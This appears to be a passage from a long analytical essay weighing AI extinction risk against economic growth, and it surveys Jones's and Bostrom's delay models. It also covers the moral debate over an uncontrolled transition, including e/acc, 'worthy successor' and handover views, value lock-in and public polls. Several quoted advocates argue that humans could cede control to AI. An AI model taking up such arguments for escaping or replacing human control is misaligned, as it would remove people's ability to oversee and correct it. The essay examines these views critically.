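|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 | 33% |
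| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 | 2% |

A yearly risk of 2% costs 12% of consumption from the start, and society should not use the AI at all, whatever the value of γ. At γ = 1, doubling the risk from 1% to 2% changes the best choice from 40 years of use to none. Jones says both risk figures are "completely made up".

In his richer model, he calculates the largest risk worth taking, assuming that the whole risk comes at once, when society adopts the AI. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year, which gives a life expectancy of 100 years. AI either raises growth to 10% or makes consumption infinite immediately, and it may also halve the death rate, which would raise life expectancy to 200 years. He discounts the future at 1% a year, after allowing for births but before allowing for deaths.

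| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth and longer lives | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption and longer lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57.2% | 93.4% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

When γ is 2, the largest risk worth taking for infinite consumption is only 7.1%. An average American already has six sevenths of the greatest possible wellbeing, so infinite consumption can add just the last seventh. After discounting, ordinary growth would supply half of that gain anyway, which leaves half of a seventh, or 7.1%.

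The choice of γ therefore matters at least as much as the size of the boom. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) treats 1.5 as a central estimate. At that value, Jones's formula gives about 17% as the highest risk worth taking in return for infinite consumption. In the 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median estimate of the risk was 5% and the mean was 16%. If AI does not lengthen lives, someone who accepts the mean estimate should refuse the gamble at γ = 2 but take it, by a narrow margin, at γ = 1.5. Someone who accepts the median should be almost indifferent at γ = 2 if AI brings 10% growth.

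### Longer lives

Longer lives raise the limits on acceptable risk so much because the ceiling on wellbeing doesn't cap their value. In Jones's model, discounting and deaths together reduce the weight of the future by 2% a year, and halving the death rate lowers this to 1.5%. This makes the future a third more valuable, which would justify a 25% risk of extinction even if nobody became any richer.

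Giving more weight to the future can make this gamble look better or worse. Jones lowers his discount rate from 1% to −0.45%. The new rate is below zero because it includes population growth, which makes later years count for more. This change lowers the limit for infinite consumption at γ = 2 from 7.1% to 3.1%, because extinction destroys more. But if AI also halves the death rate, the same change raises the limit from 30% to 91%, because every later generation gains from longer lives too.

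Part of that 91% comes from assuming that a lower death rate makes the population grow faster forever. Jones offers a simpler example without this assumption. If the same number of people are born each year and each lives twice as long, the population doubles, and someone who wants to maximize total wellbeing should accept a risk of up to 50%.

These limits are so high partly because they compare AI now with no AI ever. With the lower discount rate, a ten-year delay reduces the value of a successful transition by only about 5%. If those ten years cut the risk from 90% to 80%, waiting would nearly double the expected value. Jones acknowledges that it may be best to delay while the risk can still be reduced. Tom Houlden added pauses to the model in *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk': An Extension for EAs*, and a correction to the code in August 2025 showed that some pauses were worthwhile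 after all.

### The deaths that a delay would allow

In his 2026 paper, Bostrom bases the case for hurrying on the interests of people alive today. About 170,000 people die every day, and superintelligence might be able to prevent most of those deaths. He compares building it to a dangerous operation for a patient with severe heart disease, who may die in surgery but will certainly die without it. He rejects the comparison to Russian roulette.

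If the only alternative is never launching, a launch raises life expectancy whenever

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

where x is the chance that it kills everyone. This holds for any x below 97%. The limit drops to 33% if superintelligence adds only 20 years to people's lives. It also drops, to about 44%, if people discount future years at 3% a year, since most of the 1,400 years are then too distant to count for much. If life after the launch would also be twice as good, the limit recovers to about 72%.

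The limits are much less important once waiting is an option. The table gives Bostrom's best launch dates for various starting risks.

| Yearly cut in the risk | Discount rate | 5% risk today | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | Now | Now | Now | 14.3 years |
| 1% | 3% | Now | Now | 29.1 years | 75.8 years |
| 10% | None | Now | 8.1 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 10% | 3% | Now | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 15.8 years |
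| 50% | None | 6.8 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 50% | 3% | 7.5 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |

Each year of safety research cuts the remaining risk proportionally, so a 10% cut lowers a 50% risk to 45%. Waiting that year is worthwhile because the risk falls by 5 percentage points, while ordinary causes kill only 2.5% of people. After about nine and a half years, the risk is below 19%, so another year of research would remove less than 2 points, and ordinary deaths would outweigh the gain. Waiting is worthwhile for longest when safety research is slow but still reduces the risk.

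However, the model overstates how many people would die during a short delay. It assumes everyone has a 2.5% chance of dying each year, but 170,000 deaths a day is about 62 million a year, or less than 0.8% of the world's population. At that lower death rate, if the risk of catastrophe falls by a tenth each year, waiting another year is worthwhile whenever the risk is above about 6%, compared with 19% in the model. The difference matters less for long delays, since death rates would rise as today's population aged.

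One of Bostrom's refinements allows for people valuing their thousandth year less than their next one, but the effect is mild. With the value he takes from health research, someone would accept a gamble between doubling their remaining life and dying at once if the chance of doubling it was above about 60%. Another refinement assumes that safety research speeds up once developers have a finished system to study, so that the risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for about four months and 25% a year for the following year. If such a system existed today, the best pause would be about four months at a starting risk of 5%, 1.3 years at 20%, and 6.3 years at 80%.

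Bostrom therefore advises being "swift to harbor, slow to berth", or reaching the capability quickly and then pausing before using it widely. The plan requires that someone can hold a finished superintelligence safely while researchers examine it, and OpenAI's containment failures in 2026 are a reason to doubt this. A rival might also launch first. Bostrom lists many ways a pause could backfire. For example, governments might exempt military AI, or an early pause that seemed pointless might make people unwilling to pause later.

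### Objections to Bostrom's calculation

Jan Kulveit, a co-author of *Gradual Disempowerment*, objects that the calculation leaves out much of what living people want. In the comments on the online version of Bostrom's paper, he writes that people want their children to have happy lives, want the world not to end, and may want to live in a world they understand. He thinks the surgery analogy fails because a patient can refuse an operation, while here a planner would decide for everyone. Bostrom answers that analyzing the patient's interests can inform the choice without settling who should make it.

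Kulveit's objection is especially relevant to an unmanageable transition. Jones and Bostrom both model catastrophe as death. A future in which everyone lived comfortably for 1,400 years but had no say in what happened would count as a complete success in Bostrom's model.

Another commenter argues that the choice of moral view decides the answer before any calculation. If only people now alive count, and only AI can save them from old age, they should take enormous risks. Earlier generations could have used the same reasoning to gamble everything on a tiny chance of immortality, and we might not be here. Bostrom treats this view as one part of a more complicated morality and doesn't claim that it is correct. He argues that governments already spend far more on living citizens than on distant generations. A third commenter cites a study by Schubert and colleagues, in which people did not find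 human extinction uniquely bad when asked in the simplest way.

The 97% figure also relies on an average over people that few would accept. Bostrom says the risk can stand for the expected share of humanity that dies, so a launch certain to kill 96% of people and give the rest 1,400 years would pass the test. The figure marks the risk at which a launch stops raising average life expectancy. The paper heads its table "Acceptable AI-risk", but a launch can raise that average without being worth the risk.

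Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, calls the paper a case for accelerating AI, a position he finds abhorrent in present circumstances. He is 58 and fears that AI will kill him before he reaches 65. His criticism is too harsh, since waiting for years is often best in the paper's model when the risk is high. But launching at once is best if the risk is 5% and falls by a tenth each year, though with the actual death rate the choice between launching and waiting becomes close even in that case.

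### Ten million years for one percentage point

Twenty-three years earlier, Bostrom had reached almost the opposite conclusion in *Astronomical Waste* (2003), starting instead from a count of everyone who could ever live. He estimates that our local supercluster of galaxies has about 10 trillion stars and that each could support 10 billion people. On those figures, every second of delay in settling the supercluster loses more than 10 trillion potential lives.

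Bostrom shows that this favours safety, even though it seems to favour speed. Galaxies last for billions of years, so even a long delay wastes only a small part of the available time, whereas extinction loses all of it. If the usable future lasts more than a billion years, cutting existential risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of over 10 million years.

The two papers are consistent, because the earlier one says that someone who cares only about existing people would have to balance speed against safety. But the 10-million-year figure depends heavily on giving full weight to people in the distant future. If the value of the future is otherwise spread evenly over time, discounting it at just 1% a year reduces the worthwhile delay from 10 million years to one year. Bostrom says that "some degree" of discounting would leave his conclusion intact, but the rate has to be far below those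 that economists normally use. He also assumes that future lives would be worthwhile and that they depend on the survival of intelligent life from Earth. The second assumption raises the question of whether non-human successors would count.

### Growing out of danger

Some economists doubt that slowing down makes people safer. In an early draft, Aschenbrenner argued that humanity may be living in a "time of perils", in which it can destroy itself but is not yet rich enough to spend much on safety. In later work, he and Philip Trammell distinguish state risk, which comes from having a dangerous technology, from transition risk, which comes from developing a new one.

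State risk builds up the longer humanity stays in a vulnerable state. If nuclear weapons and engineered diseases bring a 0.1% chance of catastrophe each year and technology stands still, humanity has a 37% chance of surviving for a thousand years and almost no chance of surviving for ten thousand. It can survive in the long run only by reaching a safer state, and getting there faster reduces the total risk. At the same annual risk, making a century's worth of technological progress in 50 years would cut the chance of catastrophe along the way from 9.5% to 4.9%.

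Trammell and Aschenbrenner also give a reason to expect that safer state. As people get richer, they value extra consumption less and survival more, so they spend a growing share of their income on safety. Risk first rises and then falls, as pollution has been thought to do as countries develop. In their model, risk falls fast enough to give humanity a chance of surviving indefinitely only if γ is above 1, the same condition that puts a ceiling on wellbeing in Jones's model.

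In a simulation with γ at 1.5, growth at 2% a year and today's risk at 0.1% a year, humanity has about a 65% chance of long-term survival. Jumping ten years ahead raises that chance by 0.7 percentage points, a real but small benefit. If a ten-year delay cut the risk from advanced AI from 5% to 3%, it would increase the chance of long-term survival on balance.

The argument can fail in at least three ways:

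- Speed may itself be dangerous. If technology moves twice as fast and the yearly transition risk doubles, the total stays the same, because the danger lasts half as long. If the yearly risk quadruples, the total doubles. Institutions that can't speed up along with technology are a reason to expect something like this in an intelligence explosion.
- Dangerous technologies may speed up more than protective ones. The result for state risk applies when everything accelerates together, but AI may advance software much faster than it advances vaccine trials.
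- Governments may not respond well. The model has a single planner who buys more safety as people get richer. In a discussion of *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, Aschenbrenner's draft, Carl Shulman objected that fear of a rival can drive spending on dangerous technology however rich a country is.

In the model, good policy can make faster development safer, but this result depends partly on the assumption that one safety measure can cover several projects at once. That assumption holds for monitoring wastewater for new diseases, but not for protective equipment that every laboratory must buy.

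A newer version by Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) concludes that the growth rate that minimizes risk is typically above zero and "may easily be high". If the safest growth rate is 1% and the economy is growing at 2%, stopping growth completely could be a mistake, but slowing down would still reduce the risk. The finding therefore doesn't imply that slowing down usually makes catastrophe more likely, although 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a business commentary, interprets it that way.

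### What one percentage point is worth

These models address different questions, but most of them can be used to calculate how long a delay would be worth accepting to cut the risk of catastrophe from 1% to zero. The answers below follow from each model's assumptions.

| Whose welfare counts, and how | Longest worthwhile delay |
|---|---|
| Everyone who could ever live, without discounting (Bostrom 2003) | Over 10 million years |
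| The same people, discounted at 1% a year | 1 year |
| Long-term survival only, with a background risk of 0.1% a year (Trammell and Aschenbrenner) | 10 years |
| Present and future people, with infinite consumption and γ = 2 (Jones) | Nearly 4 years |
| The same, but AI also halves the death rate | About 17 months |
| Only people alive today, without discounting (Bostrom 2026) | 5 months |
| The same, with the actual death rate | About 17 months |

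Apart from the first row, the answers run from months to a decade. A delay of a year or two is therefore worthwhile in nearly every row if it removes a few percentage points of risk, but in very few if it removes a tenth of a point. People who disagree about the value of future generations could still agree on a short delay if they agreed on how much it would reduce the risk, which nobody has measured. A delay can't remove more risk than there is, so someone who thinks the risk is 0.12%, as the sceptical forecasters in one study did, has little reason to wait under any of these views except the one that counts the distant future in full.

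### Who gains

Averages also hide conflicts between people, who would all be affected by the same decision. In Jones's first model, with γ at 2 and a yearly extinction risk of 2%, an average American should refuse to use the AI. Someone who consumes half as much should use it until their consumption has risen by about 70%, at a total extinction risk of 10%.

Poorer people benefit from the gamble only if the gains reach them, and in Jones's model everyone gets the same growth. If instead a tenth of people received infinite consumption and everyone else stayed on their old path, the largest risk worth taking at γ = 2, judged by average welfare, would fall from 7.1% to about 0.8%. The other nine tenths would gain nothing, so for them no risk would be worth taking.

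Preferred launch dates differ just as sharply by age. In Bostrom's model, if the risk of catastrophe starts at 50% and falls by a tenth each year, someone with 10 years to live should want to wait about four months, and someone with 60 years to live nearly 13 years. Bostrom argues that giving priority to the worst off would favour an earlier launch, because people who are old, sick or poor have less to lose and less time to wait. It would favour a later launch if people who reach about 70 have already had a full life and gain little from more years, because a failed launch would then mainly take years from the young. He rejects this view, partly because old people seem to disagree with it. In one study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, more than two thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year of life in exchange for excellent health.

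The people who decide whether to launch AGI may have different interests from everyone else. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* finds that a risk of a few percent could be a reasonable gamble for humanity, but that selfish people who value their own survival would accept a higher one. Better safety techniques could therefore backfire. If a technique cuts the risk of a launch from 40% to 20%, a developer who would have waited may go ahead, exposing everyone else to a 20% risk that they would otherwise have avoided for now.

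## Moral arguments about a transition that no one controls

Calculations that weigh risk against growth usually count a future as a success if people are alive, rich and healthy, even if they no longer decide anything. Some people defend that judgment openly. Others think trying to control the transition would make it worse.

People can lose control of how and when advanced AI arrives, or of who makes the decisions afterwards. A cautious government could spend fifty years testing an AI system and then hand it all power, while a reckless race could, with luck, end in a world that people still run. An argument for accepting one loss may therefore not support accepting the other.

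### Unplanned order

In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen (2023) argues for leaving technology to markets. He draws on the economist Friedrich Hayek, who held that no central planner can know what millions of buyers and sellers know about their own needs and costs. In Hayek's view, prices combine that knowledge, so an economy that nobody directs serves people better than one run by officials. Citing Nordhaus, Andreessen adds that inventors keep only about 2% of the value they create and everyone else gets the rest. He wants people to speed technology up deliberately. He writes that slowing AI down would lead to deaths that AI could have prevented, which he calls "a form of murder".

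Hayek's argument is strong against a ministry that tries to set the prices of a million products, but weaker when a sale harms people who took no part in it, because the price leaves that harm out. A company that trains a dangerous model pays for its chips and electricity but not for the risk to everyone else, so it has too little reason to avoid it. Markets also depend on forms of control other than central planning, since buyers can refuse a product and courts can enforce a contract or order a recall. Hayek argues for spreading control among many people, which is very different from a process that no one can stop.

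Markets serve people because people have money to spend. Andreessen expects this to continue because, under the theory of comparative advantage, even someone worse than a machine at everything can find useful work. But the theory doesn't guarantee a living wage. If a machine can do an hour of someone's work for ten cents, and companies can build as many machines as they like, no employer will pay that person much more than ten cents an hour.

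Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, an online movement that began in 2022, makes a more sweeping argument based on thermodynamics. In *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, an early statement of the movement's principles, the pseudonymous writers Beff Jezos (the physicist Guillaume Verdon) and Bayeslord argue that physical law favours arrangements of matter that capture more energy and disperse it, such as life and, on a larger scale, capitalism. The movement aims to follow the "will of the universe" by speeding up this capture and dispersal of energy. It has "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate", so it does not require future minds to be human.

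Even if e/acc's physics is right, its moral conclusion doesn't follow. One participant in the discussion *What are some good critiques of e/acc* calls this inference the naturalistic fallacy, because what the universe does isn't automatically good. A reader of the *Notes* imagines a doctor who won't treat a woman's cancer because the universe wills that her body return its nutrients to the soil. According to the discussion participant, e/acc supporters respond that fighting the universe is pointless. That response claims the outcome is inevitable, which is no reason to think it would be good.

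Jezos and Bayeslord also make an argument that doesn't depend on a cosmic purpose. They cite a theorem by the biologist R. A. Fisher that natural selection raises average fitness faster when fitness varies more. Suppose half the companies in an economy grow by 10% a year and the other half, equally large, by 30%. Average growth is 20%. After a year the faster companies make up 54% of the total, which raises the average to 20.8%. If the two halves had grown by 0% and 40%, the average would have risen to 23.3%. A regulator who made every company do the same thing would eliminate this benefit.

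But selection raises the average only if failures leave everyone else unharmed. If ten companies each try a different experiment with a 2% chance of a worldwide catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe is about 18%. Selection also favours whatever grows, whether or not anyone values it.

A commenter defending e/acc in the discussion of *Based Beff Jezos and the Accelerationists* says the main disagreement is about whether markets alone make AI behave well. The commenter adds that Jezos does not want AI to kill everyone, because he thinks a world with less consciousness would have less value. The *Notes* dismiss the danger that unconscious machines will take over, because conscious ones would supposedly outcompete them. Jezos and Bayeslord offer no evidence for this, and competition would tend to eliminate consciousness if it used energy without improving performance.

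### The people at the controls

Someone who doubts that markets always work might still prefer an uncontrolled transition because they fear whoever would control it. In a June 2022 post reproduced by Know Your Meme, Jezos described e/acc as a reaction by engineers against "technocrats and authoritarians" who wanted to be the "gatekeepers and controllers" of AI. The *Notes* add that top-down control fails if corruption reaches the top. To stop every AI developer in the world, governments might have to watch every large data centre and many researchers, and later governments would inherit those surveillance powers.

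The people who control AI development today are also few. Qureshi summarizes an interview whose guest argues that so few people can build leading models that their personal beliefs may shape decisions for all of civilization. O'Sullivan (2025), in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, criticizes technologists who call superintelligence inevitable and say that only they can keep humanity safe from it. Even Sam Altman has said that if he weren't involved, he would wonder why these people get to decide what happens to him, as Torres (2026) notes in *Would the Singularity Foment War?*

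Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, applies the same suspicion to companies that emphasize safety. In *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026), he criticizes a plan that Scott Alexander wants to keep available, in which the responsible companies build very powerful AI as fast as they can, use their lead to make it safer, and release it just before less careful rivals catch up. Buterin thinks this is functionally the same as the openly nationalistic plan to win the race, because in both, people who consider themselves the good guys speed up to get there first. He says he has only medium confidence in his argument.

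Fear of concentrated power is a good reason to limit what any controller can do, but not to give up control altogether, because an uncontrolled race could also leave one group in charge. Suppose the leading company is six months ahead, and then both it and its rival begin to progress ten times as fast. The leader is still six months ahead, but that gap now equals five years of progress at the old pace.

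A power to stop AI is also less dangerous than a power to direct it. In 2025 Buterin described a "soft pause" that could cut the world's available computing power by 90–99% for a year or two. Large AI machines would need new signatures every week from three international bodies. The same signatures would authorize every machine, so officials couldn't halt their rivals while exempting themselves. Nor could they use the switch to build anything. Any of the three bodies could still threaten to withhold its signature, so the scheme would reduce the danger of abuse but not remove it.

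### Worthy successors

Other defenders accept that people will lose control and see nothing wrong with that, because machines may deserve control more. The roboticist Hans Moravec, in *Mind Children* (1988) and *Robot* (1999), regarded future machines as humanity's offspring. He thought people should give them every advantage and bow out once they could no longer contribute.

Richard Sutton, who won the Turing Award for his work on AI, also compares AI systems to children. He asks whether parents would want a button that turns off a child who does the wrong thing, according to Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'*. Asked whether he would be at peace with AI wiping out humanity, he replied, "I don't think there's anything sacred about human DNA". In an October 2026 post, Elon Musk called spreading superintelligence to the stars "a great success condition for a biological bootloader". A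 bootloader is the small program that starts a computer's main system. Torres notes that many people took Musk to mean that machines should replace humanity. However, Musk didn't say in the post what should happen to people afterwards.

The entrepreneur Daniel Faggella sets a stricter standard. A Wired report, republished by the Center for Genetics and Society, describes his "worthy successor" as an intelligence so powerful and wise that people would gladly let it, instead of humanity, "determine the future path of life itself". Faggella considers consciousness essential and has called the present race to build such AI reckless. The cosmologist Martin Rees similarly argues, on Faggella's podcast The Trajectory, that people should step aside if the machines are conscious.

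These arguments begin with the reasonable premise that if a machine could feel and care about things as people do, it would be wrong to ignore its interests just because it is made of silicon. *Sacrificing Humans for Insects and AI*, a review of three books on moral standing, raises the possibility that the interests of AI systems could outweigh human ones.

Even if machines would be happier than people, that wouldn't by itself give anyone the right to replace the people who already exist. A happy couple don't lose their claim to their house because a happier couple would like to live there. If machines had interests, we would have a reason to share the world with them. One commenter on *Alignment and succession*, replying to a critique of the successor argument, imagines a forest full of bears and wolves that never attack people. The commenter would be delighted if such a forest existed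 somewhere, but wouldn't want to replace every forest on Earth with it, because variety has value.

Moral views that add up wellbeing make it easier to defend replacing humans with machines. If a machine civilization might contain 1,000 times as much worthwhile experience as a human one, even a 1% chance that the machines can feel anything would give it ten times the expected value. Many people would take that as a reason to reject such views. But someone who accepts them should still want to wait and check whether the machines can feel. If a century of research raised the chance from 1% to 50%, the expected value would be 50 times higher, and the delay would use up very little of a future that could last billions of years.

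Sutton's comparison of AI to children has a similar weakness. Parents don't design their children, but they know roughly what to expect because children inherit human emotions. AI learns from human writing, which gives us much less assurance about how it will behave. No ordinary child can grow up to kill everyone, and society does restrain adults who become dangerous.

Vallor (2024), a philosopher of technology, argues in *The Danger Of Superhuman AI Is Not What You Think* that the standard for calling AI "superhuman" leaves out what is most important about being human. A machine could surpass people at every task in a test and still lack whatever makes a life worth living.

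An uncontrolled race is a poor way to get what Faggella calls a worthy successor. Competition rewards machines that sell well or win wars, and no one would have to check whether they were wise or conscious. Enforcing Faggella's standard requires someone with the power to reject a machine that fails it.

### Intelligence and better values

If greater intelligence brought better values, people might not need to check the values of a more intelligent mind. This would require that some values really are better than others, that a sufficiently intelligent mind would discover them, and that it would then follow them. History gives some support for this hope, since people came to reject slavery partly because they recognized that the arguments for it were bad.

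The last step is the hardest to defend. In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), Bostrom proposed the orthogonality thesis, that almost any level of intelligence could be combined with almost any final goal. An AI whose only goal was to make paperclips would get better at making them as it became more intelligent. It might fully understand why people objected, but use that understanding only to predict what they would do.

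People also often fail to act on their moral beliefs. Eric Schwitzgebel and Joshua Rust surveyed American professors for *The Moral Behavior of Ethics Professors* (2014). Among ethicists, 60% rated regularly eating mammal meat as morally bad, compared with 19% of professors outside philosophy. But 37% of the ethicists had eaten such meat at their last evening meal, not much below the 45% of professors outside philosophy. People are imperfect evidence about machines, but this at least shows that skill in moral reasoning doesn't guarantee better behaviour.

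The orthogonality thesis concerns which minds are possible, so it doesn't show that AI will have bad goals. An AI's goals also depend on its training, and developers train AI on human writing and reward behaviour they approve of. In *The Problem*, Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute make the stronger claim that superintelligent AI is very likely to pursue the wrong goals. They expect human extinction if researchers build such AI with anything like present methods. To support their claim about goals, they need evidence about how training shapes them. Anyone who wants to give up control because AI will be good needs the same kind of evidence.

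Alexander's version avoids part of this problem. Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, quotes him as willing to let a godlike AI choose its own direction and humanity's, provided people had first determined to their own satisfaction that it was fully aligned. Teslo doubts they could ever determine this. If they could, they would have stayed in control of the transition until they chose to give it up, so Alexander's argument doesn't support losing control by accident.

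### Relinquishment, defence and merging

In *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us* (2000), Bill Joy, then chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, argued that people should not develop some technologies at all. He warned that humanity was entering the new century with "no plan, no control, no brakes". He was most worried about genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics, because their products could copy themselves and because small groups could use these technologies without the rare materials that nuclear weapons need.

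This argument depends on how many people can cause a catastrophe. If 1,000 people can, and each has a one in 100,000 chance of doing so in a given year, the yearly risk is about 1%. With a million such people at the same odds, there would be about ten catastrophes a year on average. Joy therefore wanted to limit the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge, an approach he called relinquishment.

Joy first became alarmed after a conversation with the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who replied to him at length in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). Kurzweil argued that a broad ban would deprive people of cures, require a totalitarian state to enforce it, and drive research underground, leaving responsible scientists unable to build defences against it. But he accepted "fine-grained" relinquishment, such as a ban on machines that can copy themselves in the natural environment, so he and Joy disagreed mainly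 about how much to give up.

Kurzweil hopes people will merge with machines. He expects tiny devices in the brain to connect people to computers, with most of their thinking happening outside the skull by about 2045. People would then be part of the superintelligence, so there would be no separate one to take control from them. This would be an attractive solution, but software can improve without waiting for brain implants to become safe, so a separate superintelligence might arrive first. Whoever owned the computers might also have a great deal of power over the minds that ran on them.

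People who didn't want to merge with machines might see little difference between merging and being replaced. Torres (2026) points out in *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading* that many technologists who oppose replacement by AI still want transformed humans to take the place of the biological species. Joy doubted that someone who moved into a machine would still be the same person, or even human.

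Buterin favours speeding up technologies that make it easier to protect people than to attack them, an approach he has called d/acc since 2023. The "d" stands for words such as "defensive" and "decentralized". His examples include vaccines, cleaner indoor air and more secure software. In Joy's terms, if better defences reduced the number of people able to cause a catastrophe from a million to 1,000, the yearly risk would return to about 1%. But general AI research helps attackers as well as defenders, and cleaner air would do little against a hostile superintelligence. Buterin's soft pause would give defenders more time.

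In *Being Against Handoverism*, Mowshowitz (2026) argues that every plan he knows of for keeping control of superintelligence would either fail or end in something worse than handing control to AI, so the only option better than a handover is not to build superintelligence. He writes that most AI companies know a handover is unwelcome but have no better solution. Dario Amodei has rejected a handover. In *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, Williams (2026) doubts that he means it because of his earlier writing and more explicit statements by other leaders of Anthropic.

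Most of these people want very capable AI, but they differ over how to get it and who should be in charge afterwards.

| | How AI should develop | Who should decide afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Andreessen | Fast, through markets | People |
| Effective accelerationism | Fast, through competition | Whichever minds prevail |
| Faggella | Carefully, until a successor is worthy | The successor |
| Alexander | With the responsible companies ahead | An AI that people have found to be benevolent |
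| Kurzweil | Fast, with defences and a few narrow bans | People merged with machines |
| Buterin | Defensive technologies first, with a way to pause | People, with power widely shared |
| Joy | Not at all for the most dangerous technologies | People |

Only effective accelerationists clearly accept both a transition and an outcome that people don't control. Andreessen opposes most restraints, but his support for technology depends on his prediction that people "will always be the masters of technology". If he came to expect an unmanageable transition, his manifesto would give him no reason to welcome it.

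### Living under a benevolent ruler

Zhou (2026), in *Spitting in the Face of Glaude*, recoils from a future in which AI does everything essential and "loving, paternalistic intelligences" look after people, even if the machines turn out to be kind and competent. Teslo finds many people in San Francisco's AI circles relaxed about such a future and asks what democracy would mean in it.

Their objection makes sense if there is more to morality than wellbeing. In *Once More Without Feeling*, Mogensen describes a "morality of respect", based on recognizing the authority of rational agents to run their own lives "even if they do so imprudently". An AI that overruled people for their own good could make them happier and still wrong them. Mogensen also asks whether a being could deserve this respect without wellbeing. If so, some machines might have the same claim to govern themselves, and people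 could wrong those machines by controlling them.

Defenders of a handover can reply that people have little control now. One voter among 100 million almost never decides an election, and nobody chose the English language. Andreessen admits that machines take some choices away but thinks abundance more than makes up for this. He could be right about private choices, since people who don't need to work can choose where to live and what to study.

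Collective control is also valuable because it lets people remove a ruler who goes wrong. The philosopher Philip Pettit argues that a slave with a kind master is still not free, because the master can interfere at any time. People who depended on an AI's goodwill would be in a similar position, however well it treated them.

Moral mistakes could also become permanent. Human tyrannies end partly because rulers die and subordinates disobey, but AI doesn't age, and it can copy its goals exactly. In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), MacAskill calls this danger value lock-in. An empire that had permanently fixed its values in 1750 would probably still allow slavery. Suppose each generation has a 10% chance of correcting a serious moral mistake. Over 40 generations, or about a thousand years, the chance that at least one corrects it is 98.5%, but that chance falls to zero if an AI enforces the mistake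 forever.

Lock-in is also a danger when humans control the transition. A small group that managed it perfectly could use AI to make its own values permanent, which is the best reason to take the fear of controllers seriously. A permanent ban on machine minds would also impose today's judgment on later generations. People who worry about lock-in should therefore prefer arrangements that those generations can change.

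### The missing consent

Most of the people who would bear the risk have had no say in it. Teslo asks what role the consent of most of humanity would play in a handover, and the same question applies to a race.

No one consented to the Industrial Revolution, and if a transition required the consent of all eight billion people, each would have a veto and nothing important would ever happen. Delay also affects people without their consent, such as patients who might die waiting for a cure. Future generations can't consent to any choice made now.

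These replies show that unanimous consent is too much to ask. It is more reasonable to require anyone who wants to impose a grave and irreversible risk on others to get permission, through a process that those people can influence and that can end in refusal. Governments already require permission to build a nuclear power plant, which poses a much smaller risk. Parliaments could pass factory laws after they had seen the harm done by the Industrial Revolution, but nobody could correct human extinction or a permanent loss of control.

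### What people say they want

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was "strong public buy-in" and broad scientific consensus that development would be safe and controllable. Its introduction says that AI tools may bring "unprecedented health and prosperity", so someone can sign it and still want very advanced technology. The statement doesn't say how to measure the consensus or the buy-in.

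The statement later reached 71,390 signatures. Early signatories included Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Steve Bannon, Susan Rice and five Nobel laureates, according to *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026). The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* calls them the broadest group ever to sign an open letter about AI safety. The mix of signatories is evidence that concern crosses political lines, but a petition can't show what share of the public agrees, because only supporters sign.

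Polls are better for that. The institute commissioned its own, and Gallup and the Pew Research Center also surveyed Americans in 2025.

| Poll | Question | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute, about 2,000 adults, autumn 2025 | Views on developing superintelligence and regulating AI | 64% say not to develop it until scientists agree it is safe and controllable; 73% want robust regulation; 5% support the unregulated status quo |
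| Gallup, 3,128 adults, April–May 2025 | Keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI develops more slowly, or develop AI as fast as possible even if that means fewer rules? | 80% keep the rules; 9% go as fast as possible |
| Pew, 5,023 adults, June 2025 | Does the increased use of AI in daily life make you more concerned or more excited? | 50% more concerned; 10% more excited; 38% equally both |

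Gallup's question is the most useful of these because it mentions a drawback, slower development. But it combines safety with data security, so someone who cared only about privacy might give the same answer as someone who feared extinction. Pew asked about AI in daily life, which has little to do with superintelligence.

The institute campaigns on this subject, and its supporters overstate its results. Its president, Max Tegmark, said that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". He seems to have subtracted the 5% who support the status quo from 100%, which counts everyone who was unsure as an opponent. Mowshowitz's *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* reports the 64% as agreement with the whole statement, but by Hardin's description it covers only the condition about scientific agreement.

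All three polls covered only the United States, where about 4% of the world's people live, and none asked whether people would accept rule by a benevolent AI. Williams calls a handover "extremely unpopular" with the public and cites Teslo's estimate that 30–40% of the AI safety community supports one. That estimate does not come from a survey, but if it is even roughly right, many of the people closest to the decision want something that most others don't.

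Public opinion bears directly on whether the transition is legitimate. If the objection is that nobody asked the public, then the public has to be asked, and a company can't claim to race on the public's behalf when most people want it to slow down. But a poll falls well short of consent, because answers change with the wording and few respondents have thought about the arguments for long. An election would carry more weight, as would a citizens' assembly, in which randomly chosen people study a question before deciding.

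Polls can't show whether the result would be good. In Gallup's polls, approval of marriage between Black and white people rose from 4% of Americans in 1958 to 94% in 2021, but such marriages were no worse in 1958. Polls also can't include future generations, or machines that might one day have interests of their own. Sutton or Faggella could therefore accept these poll results and say that the public is wrong about successors. They would still have to explain what entitled anyone to act on that view against most people's wishes, since even a doctor who is right that an operation would help needs the patient's permission.
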